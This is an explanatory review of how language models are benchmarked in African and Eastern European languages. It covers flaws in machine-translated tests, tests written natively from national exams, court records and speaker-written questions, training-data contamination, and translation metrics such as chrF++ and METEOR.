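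The team also tried to remove bad translations automatically by having Gemma 3 27B mark errors and dropping questions with more than two major ones. They write that this narrowed the difference between Aya-101's scores on the two versions in most cases, but their table shows this in only 12 of 35 comparisons. An earlier version of the work, *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024), called machine translation a reliable alternative to human translation. The 2025 paper calls it "not yet a fully reliable method", which fits the results better.

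### Translationese

Models did better on the machine translation in six of the nine Swahili comparisons in the table above. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that translationese may explain such results. A model that learned mostly from English may handle Swahili with English sentence patterns better than the Swahili a person would write.

Newer translation systems show the effect more clearly. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent open models that choose between fixed options, for example to decide which tool a program should use. Each model answered the same questions in English, in the human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from Belebele and XNLI and covered 23 combinations of test and language. In all 23, the models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one, although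 only 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

The gap on Belebele is 4.7 points with the human translation and 1.1 points with the language model's translation. The human translation may contain mistakes that the language model avoided, or the language model's wording may be closer to English and therefore easier. Du and colleagues think the second explanation is plausible, and warn that tests translated by language models can hide a gap that human translations would reveal.

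Their results for Swahili are consistent with this. The models scored 7.3 points lower in Swahili than in English over all the parallel questions, and 8.8 points lower on the human-translated ones. For Russian, the two gaps were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.1 points. The choice of translator seems to matter more for Swahili than for Russian, though the human-translated questions also cover a different mix of tasks.

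Gemini wrote the new translations used to repair MGSM, so some of the improvement may come from wording that is easier for models, as well as from removing errors.

### Translating the question and its answers together

For many existing translations, the software translated each question separately from its possible answers, so they do not always fit together. In languages with grammatical gender, this mismatch can give the answer away. Translating the question and answers together is an easy way to avoid the problem.

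*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from an earlier Ukrainian version of Winogrande, a test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. In the example, people worried that wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ____ was not ruined. The Ukrainian verb after the gap has a neuter ending. "Bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine, so a model can choose "bed" from the grammar alone. The new version removes this clue by printing all the possible verb endings.

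Yukhymenko and colleagues built an automated system that translates each question together with its options. Their most thorough method works as follows:

1. A language model writes several translations, typically five.
2. A second prompt asks a model to rank them. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the system repeats the ranking five times, and each translation appears once in every position.
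3. The model sees all five again and corrects the winner, using the others to spot mistakes.

This method takes 11 model calls per question. A shorter method takes six, because the model merges the five translations into one without ranking them. Rotating the order of the candidates reduces the position bias but does not remove it. In the Ukrainian translation of MMLU, the candidate that was second in the original list got an average rank of 2.1, while an unbiased process would give about 3.

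The team translated the tests MMLU, Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag into eight languages, six of them Eastern European. They mostly used the cheaper method, but used the ranking method for MMLU in Ukrainian, Romanian, Slovak and Bulgarian. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the new MMLU translations with those in Global MMLU. It rated the new version better for 62% of the questions in Ukrainian (and the Global MMLU version better for 14%), 60% in Romanian (19%) and 53% in Lithuanian (25%).

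Four small and mid-sized models then took the old and new versions of the tests. The table shows how many points higher they scored on the new ones. The overall figures come from the paper, and the other two columns are averages of its results for the four models. A dash means the paper doesn't give those results for individual models.

| Language | All tests | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
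| Ukrainian | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Lithuanian | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Romanian | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Slovak | 1.7 | 2.2 | – |
| Estonian | 1.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Bulgarian | 1.4 | 6.0 | −0.8 |

Winogrande is the only Estonian test with a comparison, so the two Estonian columns should match, but they don't. In Bulgarian, the Winogrande column compares the new version with an older automatic translation. Professional translators produced the older Bulgarian version of MMLU, and the models scored slightly higher on it than on the new one. The models also scored 2.5 points higher on a professional translation of Winogrande than on the new automatic one. Yukhymenko and colleagues accept that some tests still need human involvement.

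They treat higher scores as evidence of better translations. The findings of Du and colleagues make that doubtful, because a translation can raise scores by staying close to English. A better translation can even lower scores, and should do so when it removes a clue like the verb ending in the wine question. Gemini's preferences are separate evidence, but they come from one language model evaluating another's output. An error count would be more convincing if Ukrainian or Lithuanian speakers made it without knowing which version they were reading.

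### FLORES-200 and its corrections

Errors in FLORES-200 matter for more than translation tests, because Belebele takes its reading passages from it. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, for which professionals translated 3,001 English sentences into 101 languages. Reviewers checked a fifth of the translations and accepted a language's translations if their quality score reached 90 out of 100. Meta later extended the set into FLORES-200.

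Native speakers have since found many errors that this process missed. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues had volunteers, mostly students and researchers, read and correct the public sentences in their own languages. FLORES has a development set for adjusting translation systems and a test set for the final score. The table shows how many sentences in each set needed at least one correction.

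| Language | Development set (997 sentences) | Test set (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Zulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Tsonga | – | 83 (8.2%) |

Some errors change the meaning. In Hausa, the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood became a literal phrase about planned parents, and "standard business attire" became clothes of a single colour. A Northern Sotho sentence about a caesarean birth made the baby, Nadia, the patient as well. Many other corrections fix spelling errors, such as plain letters used in place of special Hausa letters.

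Spelling errors rarely matter in a multiple-choice test, but they can change the scores in a translation test. The usual automatic scores measure how closely a system's translation matches a human translation, called the reference. A system that spells a Hausa word correctly loses points if the reference misspells it. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports over 40,000 language pairs in FLORES-200, so a bad Hausa sentence is the reference for translations into Hausa from about 200 languages.

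Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that a machine produced many of the Hausa translations, because several of the wrong words match Google Translate's output. If so, the test favours systems that make the same mistakes as Google Translate.

FLORES users have also reported that the sentences in several Arabic dialects, including Moroccan, are almost the same as those in Standard Arabic. A good score in Moroccan Arabic may show little more than that a model knows Standard Arabic. FLORES-200 therefore covers somewhat fewer African language varieties than its list suggests.

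### Global MMLU

Yukhymenko and colleagues estimate that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text in Global MMLU. Google Translate translated the questions and answers separately, so the Ukrainian version has grammatical mismatches.

They also list errors of meaning in Ukrainian translations of MMLU, from Global MMLU and an older set called Okapi. In one question that asks which numbered statements are true, the option "Only I", meaning only statement one, became "Only me". In another question, an animal's "lifespan" became its "life cycle", which means something different in biology.

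Many MMLU questions also depend on knowledge that is more common in the United States than elsewhere, and correcting the language would not fix this. Singh and colleagues had people label questions by whether they needed cultural knowledge, regional knowledge, knowledge of a dialect or none of these. In the published sample, a question counts as culturally neutral only if more than half of its labellers chose "none". *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) later counted 27.8% of the questions in Global MMLU as culturally sensitive.

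Western knowledge is easy to mistake for general knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* used GPT-5.2 for the same labelling, and the model at first tended to overlook Western philosophical terms and unstated American settings. Even after the instructions were adjusted, it missed 38% of the culturally sensitive questions in a held-out sample.

These questions do not necessarily lower a model's score. A frontier model can answer many questions about American law and history, and may answer them well in Shona too. The score then overstates how useful the model is to someone in Harare who asks about Zimbabwean law. The obvious remedy is to write questions in the language itself rather than translate them.

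The cultural content of the questions seems to have little effect on how models rank, at least in northern Europe. *Gold vs. Translation* ranked 29 models on translated MMLU in five languages, including Estonian and Lithuanian. The rankings on culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.94. The paper notes, however, that Singh and colleagues found shifts in the rankings on Global MMLU. None of the five languages is African, so the result may not hold for Shona or Somali.

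### Where machine translation is good enough

The main argument for machine translation is that it can cover more languages. Rajaee and colleagues covered 198, while IrokoBench's human translators covered 17. A machine-translated test is also cheap to update, which matters now that tests become too easy for new models within a year or two.

Errors in machine-translated tests also seem to have little effect on how models rank. In the EU20 study, Thellmann and colleagues estimated what each model would have scored without translation errors. The estimates were about 1 to 5 points higher than the actual scores, but the order of the models hardly changed. Someone choosing between two models for Lithuanian can probably rely on such a test, even though its scores are too low.

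There is some evidence that newer methods also work for languages with little data. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) describes using language models to translate a harder version of MMLU. Two professional translators for each of 15 languages, including Wolof and Yoruba, then rated a sample of 280 questions. Average ratings were at least 4 out of 5 in every subject and language except law in Yoruba, which the team had to revise. A set of questions with an average of 4 could still include some broken ones, but this result is much better than one would expect from older systems.

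The argument against machine translation is that it is worst in the languages that have no other tests. NLLB-200 scored 52.5 for overlap with human translations in XLM-R's high-resource languages, 46.1 in its low-resource languages and 40.3 in languages missing from XLM-R's training data. Faults in the human translations, which are from FLORES-200, may account for part of that difference.

Translated tests can be very poor even for a national language with schools and newspapers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an audit of Icelandic tests. Raters found less than 10% of a sample of MMLU questions valid, accepted only 20% of a machine-translated version of ARC, and judged almost all of HellaSwag severely flawed. The MMLU sample was small and the raters often disagreed. They also counted bad grammar as a flaw, so the share of unusable questions must be lower than these results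 suggest. A version of Winogrande that people had translated and adapted for Iceland did much better.

Automatic checks catch only some of the problems. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a system that translates tests into Indian languages, looks for errors and repairs them. Native speakers rejected 26.9% of the translations that the system had approved. Checking only that the numbers match is weaker still. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a Chinese question about vacant apartments where the translation dropped a quantity, which changed the correct answer from 40 to 500. A number check found some such errors but missed others, and the study does not establish how many remain.

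For languages like Polish, Ukrainian and Romanian, a careful machine translation is good enough to compare models, and a few speakers can check enough of it to estimate the highest achievable score. It is less suitable for measuring a gap of three or four points between languages, because translation errors can change scores by that much. Results from an unchecked translation are much harder to interpret for languages like Ewe or Wolof, since translation errors may cause a low score, and a model may score well just by following English sentence patterns in Ewe words.

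Translations are also harder to check in these languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the reference translations in Fongbe, a language of Benin, averaged 2.94 out of 5 for quality, and that some were in the wrong language. The Fongbe speakers who judged the systems' translations rated their own reading at 3 out of 5 and their writing at 2, because few people have had the chance to learn to write Fongbe at school.

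## Tests written in the language itself

Some test makers avoid translation by writing new questions in the language or using ones that its speakers wrote for each other, such as those in school exams. These tests can cover grammar, law and customs that a translated American exam leaves out. They are easier to make for Eastern European state languages, because governments in the region hold exams and publish court decisions in them.

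### Seven Estonian tests

Estonian has few speakers, but it has one of the most thorough sets of native tests in either region. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) contains seven tests put together from Estonian sources.

| Test | Source | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | State school exams in seven subjects, 2003–2024 | Choose the answer | 1,614 |
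| Trivia | An Estonian quiz board game | Choose the answer | 800 |
| Declension | Pairs of an adjective and a noun | Give the requested grammatical form | 1,400 |
| Word meanings | A national dictionary database | Name the word that fits a definition | 1,000 |
| Grammar | Sentences by native and non-native students | Correct the mistakes | 3,731 |
| News | Radio news stories | Summarise in one or two sentences | 523 |
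| Speakers | Transcripts of a radio news programme | List everyone who speaks | – |

The declension test has no counterpart in the translated tests. Estonian nouns have 14 cases, so a model might have to turn *kollane päevalill* (yellow sunflower) into *kollase päevalille* (of the yellow sunflower).

The researchers tested 6 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, as chatbots are. The base models mostly got five solved examples per task and the others none, so the two groups' scores are not comparable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight instruction-tuned models.

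| Model | Exams | Trivia | Declension | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 88.9 | 95.5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 75.5 | 93.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 82.2 | 45.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 88.0 | 59.8 | 87.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.6 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Estonian | 57.5 | 58.6 | 81.1 | 32.7 |

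The top five models are within 3 points of each other on the exams but 29 points apart on the trivia questions, most of which are about Estonia. School physics is much the same everywhere, so a model can learn it from English text. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7 on all seven tests, so a newer version is not always better in a small language.

Further training on Estonian raised Llama's declension score from 10% to 81% but its exam score by only 3 points. Gemma 3 27B scores 18 points higher than this Estonian-trained Llama on the exams but gets half as many word forms right. Someone who needs a model to write correct Estonian would therefore choose the wrong one if they relied on the exam results.

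The grammar score for each sentence is 1/(1 + the number of characters that differ from the official correction). A perfect correction earns 1, one wrong letter 0.5 and four wrong letters 0.2. A good correction in different words scores close to zero. GPT-4o had the best average, 0.395, but this does not mean that it corrected 40% of the sentences.

### Agreement with users' preferences

Lillepalu and Alumäe then checked whether their tests predict which answers people prefer. Volunteers saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and picked the better answer or declared a tie. The comparison covered 12 models and 57 open questions.

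The exam scores correlated most strongly with the volunteers' ratings (0.86), followed by the scores for word meanings (0.80). The scores for grammar (0.48) and news summaries (0.44) had the weakest correlations. The news score counts how many words a summary shares with one human-written summary, and the small Estonian version of Llama scored higher on it than every commercial model.

Twelve models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.86 from one of 0.80. Much of the exams' correlation also comes from three weak models that did badly on everything. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.84 for all 12 models but only about 0.54 without those three. GPT-4o scored 90% on the exams and Gemma 2 27B scored 76%, yet the volunteers rated Gemma's answers higher. The exams are useful for separating poor models from good ones, but less useful for choosing between two good ones.

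Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the same answers by comparing them, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the volunteers'. It did not obviously favour itself, as it ranked itself third while the volunteers ranked it first.

Some evidence suggests that native tests predict people's preferences better than translated ones. Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models with users' votes. In Chinese, a test made from local exams correlated with the votes at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite a similar result for Korean, with 0.94 for a local test and 0.86 for a translated one. Their own study can't show whether this holds for Estonian, because it included no translated test, and 47 of the 57 questions the volunteers judged were translated from an English set.

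### Ukrainian school-leaving exams

Ukrainians applying to university take a national exam, long known as the ZNO. Researchers have turned it into several tests for language models. An early one, in *From Bytes to Borsch* (2024), has 3,063 multiple-choice questions on Ukrainian history, language and literature.

*ZNO-Eval* (Syromiatnikov, Ruvinskaya and Troynina, 2025) added mathematics and geography and kept each exam's questions together, which makes it easier to compare a model with real candidates. It also kept question types that are hard to guess. Some ask the model to put historical events in order, and a random ordering of four events has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

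The full collection has more than 7,000 questions, but the researchers tested models on only 120 to 162 per subject. Models from 2024 came close to the highest possible score in history and geography but did worse in mathematics and Ukrainian language. A translated version of MMLU would have missed the weakness in Ukrainian, since MMLU has no questions on Ukrainian grammar. The highest possible score excludes questions that depend on pictures, and the language exams the researchers chose have no essay.

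Another test, ZNO-Vision, does include pictures. *Empowering Smaller Models* (2025) reports that it has over 4,300 questions in 12 subjects. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Models for Ukrainian Language Understanding Across Academic and Cultural Domains* (2024), Gemini Pro scored 72% in history, 77% in biology and 49% in mathematics. GPT-4o scored 75% in chemistry but 17% in history, where always choosing the first answer would earn 33%. It also scored 17% on the English exam questions. GPT-4o knows English well, so the likely cause is a technical fault, such as replies that the scoring software could not read.

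### Ukrainian court decisions

*UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) has five tasks built from 2,000 decisions from 2024 in Ukraine's official register of court decisions, which holds 99.5 million documents. The table shows the best score on each task without solved examples and, where available, the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Measure | Best score | Most common answer |
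|---|---|---|---|
| Name the branch of law (4 options) | Accuracy | 97.5 | 25.0 |
| Name the type of document (4 options) | Accuracy | 84.0 | 47.3 |
| Name the subject of the case (22 options) | Accuracy | 51.1 | 30.9 |
| Predict the outcome from the facts (6 options) | Macro-F1 | 40.6 | 12.7 |
| List the laws the decision cites | F1 | 38.3 | – |

Ovcharov tested 11 models from Mistral, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do with Ukrainian law.

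Accuracy, the plain share of correct answers, is misleading in the outcome task because 61% of the cases end with the court granting the claim. A model that always answers "granted" gets 61% without reading anything. Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring each outcome separately. For one outcome,

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (actual cases + times the model gave that answer)

and macro-F1 is the average over all the outcomes. In this invented example, model A answers "granted" in all of 100 cases, while model B tries to tell them apart.

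| Outcome | Actual cases | A's answers | A correct | A's F1 | B's answers | B correct | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 60 | 100 | 60 | 75% | 50 | 33 | 60% |
| Denied | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Closed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 | 6 | 40% |
| Accuracy | | | | 60% | | | 54% |
| Macro-F1 | | | | 25% | | | 50% |

Model A has the best accuracy but is useless to a lawyer, and the real test produced a similar result. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy of the larger models, 62.3%, but a macro-F1 of only 22.7%. It recognised 97% of the granted claims and none of the guilty verdicts. Amazon's Nova Pro, with a macro-F1 of 39.4%, recognised 86% of the guilty verdicts and 43% of the denied claims.

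Macro-F1 has a weakness too, because a rare outcome counts as much as a common one, so a handful of cases can move the score. The official answers are also uncertain, because software extracted them from the text of the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 50 of them and agreed with 70%. Some of the disagreements may be Claude's mistakes, but if most are the software's, even a perfect model would score far below 100%.

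### West African school exams

Secondary-school students in Nigeria can take exams in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. In *Challenging Multimodal LLMs with African Standardized Exams*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) gave models scanned questions from these exams and had fluent speakers, mostly students, answer the same ones. The scores are percentages, and the instructions were in the language of the exam.

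| Exam | Questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Fluent speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 378 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 26.7 | 56.0 |
| Igbo | 114 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 23.7 | 52.3 |
| Hausa | 76 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 23.7 | 68.0 |

Each question has four or five options, so some of these scores are hardly better than guessing. The models are from 2024 and had to read the questions from images, so part of the problem may have been recognising Yoruba's accented letters.

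The speakers' scores are the most useful part of the study, because they show how hard the exams are. A model that got 56% on the Yoruba exam would have matched fluent speakers, though it would look weak next to one that got 90% on the Estonian exams. Without speakers' scores, it is hard to tell from a score on one country's exam how a model compares across languages.

### Cultural questions in two languages

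Another solution is to write each question in both the local language and English. For *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) hired speakers in 12 countries to write roughly 500 questions per language, each about a photograph. One question is what a traditional dish is called, and another is which Ugandan company makes the snacks on a shelf.

The paper lists 15 African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Kikuyu, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Setswana, Somali, Tigrinya, Twi, Yoruba and Zulu. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the work, gives the number as 16, in 13 countries.

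A model that fails a question in both languages probably lacks the knowledge or can't recognise what is in the photograph. If it fails only in the African language, the language is the more likely problem. The table applies this reasoning to the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | English | African languages | Points missed in English | Further points lost in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
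| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 21.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8 | 31.3 | 50.2 | 18.5 |

Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is the main obstacle, because the same models have larger language gaps on two of IrokoBench's tests than on the researchers' own test. That comparison shows the models struggle with African languages in general, but it doesn't explain why they fail these questions. Gemini loses nearly as many points in English as in the African languages. The smaller models struggle with both the questions and the languages, and their scores in African languages are so close to the 25% chance level that the gap can't show how much the languages lower their scores.

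Removing the answer options lowered Gemini's English score from 78% to 38%. Correcting for guessing would lower it only to 71%, so the options must have helped in some other way, perhaps by helping the model identify a name it could not produce unaided. Strict marking may also have contributed to the drop, since GPT-4o mini marked the answers and could have rejected valid ones.

Afri-MCQA also has recordings of the questions, which matters in countries where many people speak a language they never learned to write. The small models correctly answered 2% to 5% of the open-ended spoken questions in African languages. The Qwen models identified the language of a recording only 2% to 4% of the time, while guessing at random among the 15 languages would be right about 7% of the time. According to MBZUAI, Gemini identified the language 96% of the time.

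*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-language design to ask about social norms instead of facts. Its first version has 65 questions about Yoruba norms. In one, an elder enters a room where Ade is sitting and does not greet him. The right answer is that Ade, as the younger person, must greet first. One wrong answer is general common sense (greetings go both ways), and the other is an invented rule that sounds Yoruba (Ade must wait until the elder acknowledges him).

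| Model | Correct, English | Correct, Yoruba | Invented rule, English | Invented rule, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.4 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 | 52.3 | 4.7 | 38.5 |

Gali and colleagues attribute the lower Yoruba scores to "cultural confusion". Trouble with the language is a better explanation, at least for Llama, because the models knew most of these norms when the questions were in English. The paper also describes Llama's 52% as barely above chance, but chance with three options is 33%. GPT-5's drop comes from only six questions, and the translation could explain some of those, since people produced the second version of each question by correcting a machine translation.

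### Regional exams in INCLUDE

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses exam questions, as the Estonian and Ukrainian tests do, but covers many languages. Its 197,243 questions come from exams in 52 countries, including university entrance exams, driving tests and medical licensing exams. It covers 12 Eastern European languages but no sub-Saharan ones. Most researchers use a smaller selection with up to 550 questions per language.

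GPT-4o scored 77.3% on this selection in 2024, and Anthropic reported 90.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The strongest models' average scores are now high enough to pass most of these exams comfortably.

The history questions in INCLUDE are the clearest sign that models lack local knowledge. In some languages, INCLUDE has exams on both the region's own history and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every such language except Telugu. Its grasp of the language was the same for both, so the difference probably comes from how little it knows about the region, unless the regional exams were harder.

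An exam originally written in the language may still test knowledge that isn't local. Romanou and colleagues classed 34.4% of the questions as having the same answer anywhere, as in mathematics or physics. This figure is rough because they labelled whole exams rather than individual questions.

As with other native tests, INCLUDE's scores in different languages are not directly comparable, because the exams differ in difficulty. The limit on answer length can also create a false gap between languages. When the researchers let GPT-4o write 512 tokens instead of 50, its average score rose by only 3 points, but its score rose by 17 in Uzbek and 13 in Armenian. In those languages, it tended to explain its reasoning first and reached the 50-token limit before giving the answer.

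### Everyday knowledge in Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* covers smaller languages because speakers of those languages wrote the questions. Each question gives two solutions to an everyday problem, only one of which is right. Most of the writers worked without a language model, and some who tried one found its questions too easy or too generic. About 60% of the questions in the official set involve local foods, customs or other culture-specific details.

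The test also has a parallel set of 103 questions, which the researchers tried to keep free of local culture. They tested models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and some of the models averaged over 90% on both sets. The paper lists seven African languages among the weakest, and its main results include Eastern European languages only as part of a European average. On the parallel set, the open model Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan ones.

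The table shows the best score any model achieved in six of the seven African languages. The parallel questions have four options and the others have two, so comparing the scores requires a correction for chance.

| Language | Parallel | Parallel, corrected | Speaker-written | Speaker-written, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33 | 11 | 65 | 30 |
| Idoma | 37 | 16 | 75 | 50 |
| Isoko | 60 | 47 | 96 | 92 |
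| Urhobo | 66 | 55 | 89 | 78 |
| Lingala | 92 | 89 | 72 | 44 |
| Malagasy | 95 | 93 | 76 | 52 |

In Lingala and Malagasy, the best models handle the language well but do much worse on questions about its speakers' daily lives. The correction makes this gap larger than in the paper, where the scores drop by about 20 points. In Ekpeye and Idoma, the models can barely answer the parallel questions. They do better on the speaker-written ones, perhaps because those happen to be easier. With 100 questions per language, differences of a few points aren't meaningful, but those in Lingala and Malagasy are too large to be chance.

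### The language of the instructions

IrokoBench paired English instructions with questions in African languages, and its results could not show how much this affected scores. Three of the native tests kept the questions the same and changed only the instructions.

On INCLUDE, most models' scores with English and local-language instructions were within 1 or 2 points of each other. GPT-4o scored a point higher with instructions in the local language, while most other models scored slightly higher with English ones. In predicting court outcomes, an English prompt lowered Nova Pro's score by 5.3 points and raised Nemotron's by 5.8. Hausa instructions raised GPT-4o's score on the Hausa exam by 4 points, or three questions, and Yoruba instructions lowered Gemini's score on the Yoruba exam by 4 points.

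English instructions usually have a small effect, and whether they help or hurt depends on the model. They are therefore unlikely to explain much of the large gaps on IrokoBench, though there is little evidence from African languages.

### Exam questions in training data

Many exams are on the web with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training. This is called contamination. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *s* of new ones right, its score will be

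c + (1 − c) × s

A model that has memorised a fifth of an exam and would get 70% of new questions right scores 76% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76).

Contamination is probably much worse for Eastern European languages than for African ones. The Estonian exams came from PDF files that the state's education board produced over two decades, and 39.8% of INCLUDE's questions came from datasets that other researchers had already published. Olufemi and colleagues found it nearly impossible to get the Nigerian language exams online, so they turned to students and bookshops. Memorised answers could therefore make the difference between the regions look larger than it is.

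Romanou and colleagues planned to release INCLUDE in batches over four months to limit the risk, but this helps only until the last batch is out. Newly written questions are safer at first, but those in *Global PIQA* are now public too.

Exams can be checked for contamination because they have dates. If a model does much better on exams from before its training ended than on later ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the older ones. The Estonian and Ukrainian collections span many years, so they would suit this check. Ovcharov compared court decisions from 2020 and 2024 and found no advantage for the older ones, but the comparison covered only naming the branch of law, a task too easy for memory to matter.

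### Whose culture a test covers

A question about local culture reflects the person who wrote it. Tonja and colleagues hired their writers through the freelancing website Upwork and required fluent English, which ruled out most rural speakers and many older ones. Their Setswana questions come from Botswana, although most Setswana speakers live in South Africa. They acknowledge that the test misses differences between regions, generations and communities.

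*Global PIQA* gave its writers more freedom, but they were mostly language researchers. The organisers then used English machine translations to decide which questions were specific to a culture. Some writers did seek outside opinions, and one group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural.

The problem is most serious for norms, where speakers may disagree about the right answer. AfriNORM accepts only one answer per question, though Yoruba has some 46 million speakers. Test makers could find doubtful questions by having speakers of different ages and from different places take the test before its release. If half of them choose an answer other than the accepted one, a model that does the same may not be wrong.

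## Judging free answers with speakers, automatic scores and real users

A model that picks the right option in a test may still write a bad answer. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same questions about Igbo customs with and without answer options. A native speaker then graded the free answers to 59 of the questions. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time, but only 2.3% of its written explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97% and 26%.

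The multiple-choice questions were probably too easy. One is about a proverb on sharing goods first in the extended family and then in the smaller household. A wrong option recommends equal individual portions to promote egalitarianism, which a model can reject without knowing the proverb. Weak command of Igbo explains little of the failure, because only 4% of the answers to the English versions were correct.

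Free answers have no multiple-choice letter to check against a key, so researchers either use a formula to compare them with human-written answers or have another language model or people who speak the language grade them.

### Counting shared characters and words

AfroBench grades translations with chrF++, which Maja Popović introduced in 2017. It compares a translation with the human reference. The software cuts both texts into overlapping strings of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and also into single words and pairs of words. For each of these eight kinds of piece, it calculates two shares:

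- precision, the share of the translation's pieces that also occur in the reference
- recall, the share of the reference's pieces that also occur in the translation

It then averages each share over the eight kinds, giving P and R, and combines them:

chrF++ = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight, so leaving something out costs more than adding something.

Suppose the reference translation is the Swahili *ninasoma kitabu*, "I am reading a book". The verb *ninasoma* contains the subject ("I"), the tense and the action. The table gives the scores, in percent, of three possible translations.

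| Translation | Meaning | P | R | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ninasoma kitabu* | I am reading a book | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *nasoma kitabu* | I am reading a book (shorter verb form) | 81 | 68 | 70 |
| *unasoma kitabu* | You are reading a book | 74 | 68 | 69 |

The shorter form is correct but loses 30 points, scoring only one point higher than a translation with the wrong subject. Changing the subject in Swahili changes the verb itself, while in English the words "reading a book" stay the same. The word-based part of the score therefore counts the whole Swahili verb as wrong. Counting characters reduces this penalty because the two verbs still share most of their letters.

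Scores that rely more on whole words do worse. For *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026), a team at the French telecoms company Orange had two native speakers rate 50 sentences translated into Wolof by Google Translate. The sentences averaged 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. Their average on METEOR, an older score based on matching words, was 0.24 out of 1, and their METEOR scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the ratings for meaning.

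The researchers found three reasons: Wolof allows more than one word order, its spelling varies (*ñoo* or *ñu*, for example), and speakers accept French loanwords such as *tournoi* for "tournament" where the reference has another word. The weak correlation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because nearly all the ratings were high, leaving little variation for METEOR to predict. METEOR's low average score is stronger evidence of the problem. Lecorvé and colleagues still grade their models' Wolof translations with METEOR, so those results are a weak guide to which model translates best.

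However, counting characters is useful for flagging possible errors. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a study of scientific translation, reports both chrF, the version without word counts, and a more advanced score. A large difference between the two can reveal text that reads well but strays from what the model was supposed to write.

### Scores learned from human ratings

A learned metric is a small language model trained to predict what rating a person would give a translation. COMET is the best-known family, but its training ratings are mostly for European languages. In *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) built a version of COMET on AfroXLMR, the family of models for African languages. The ratings AfriCOMET learned from still came from outside Africa, and it was unreliable in Twi and in Luo, a language of Kenya.

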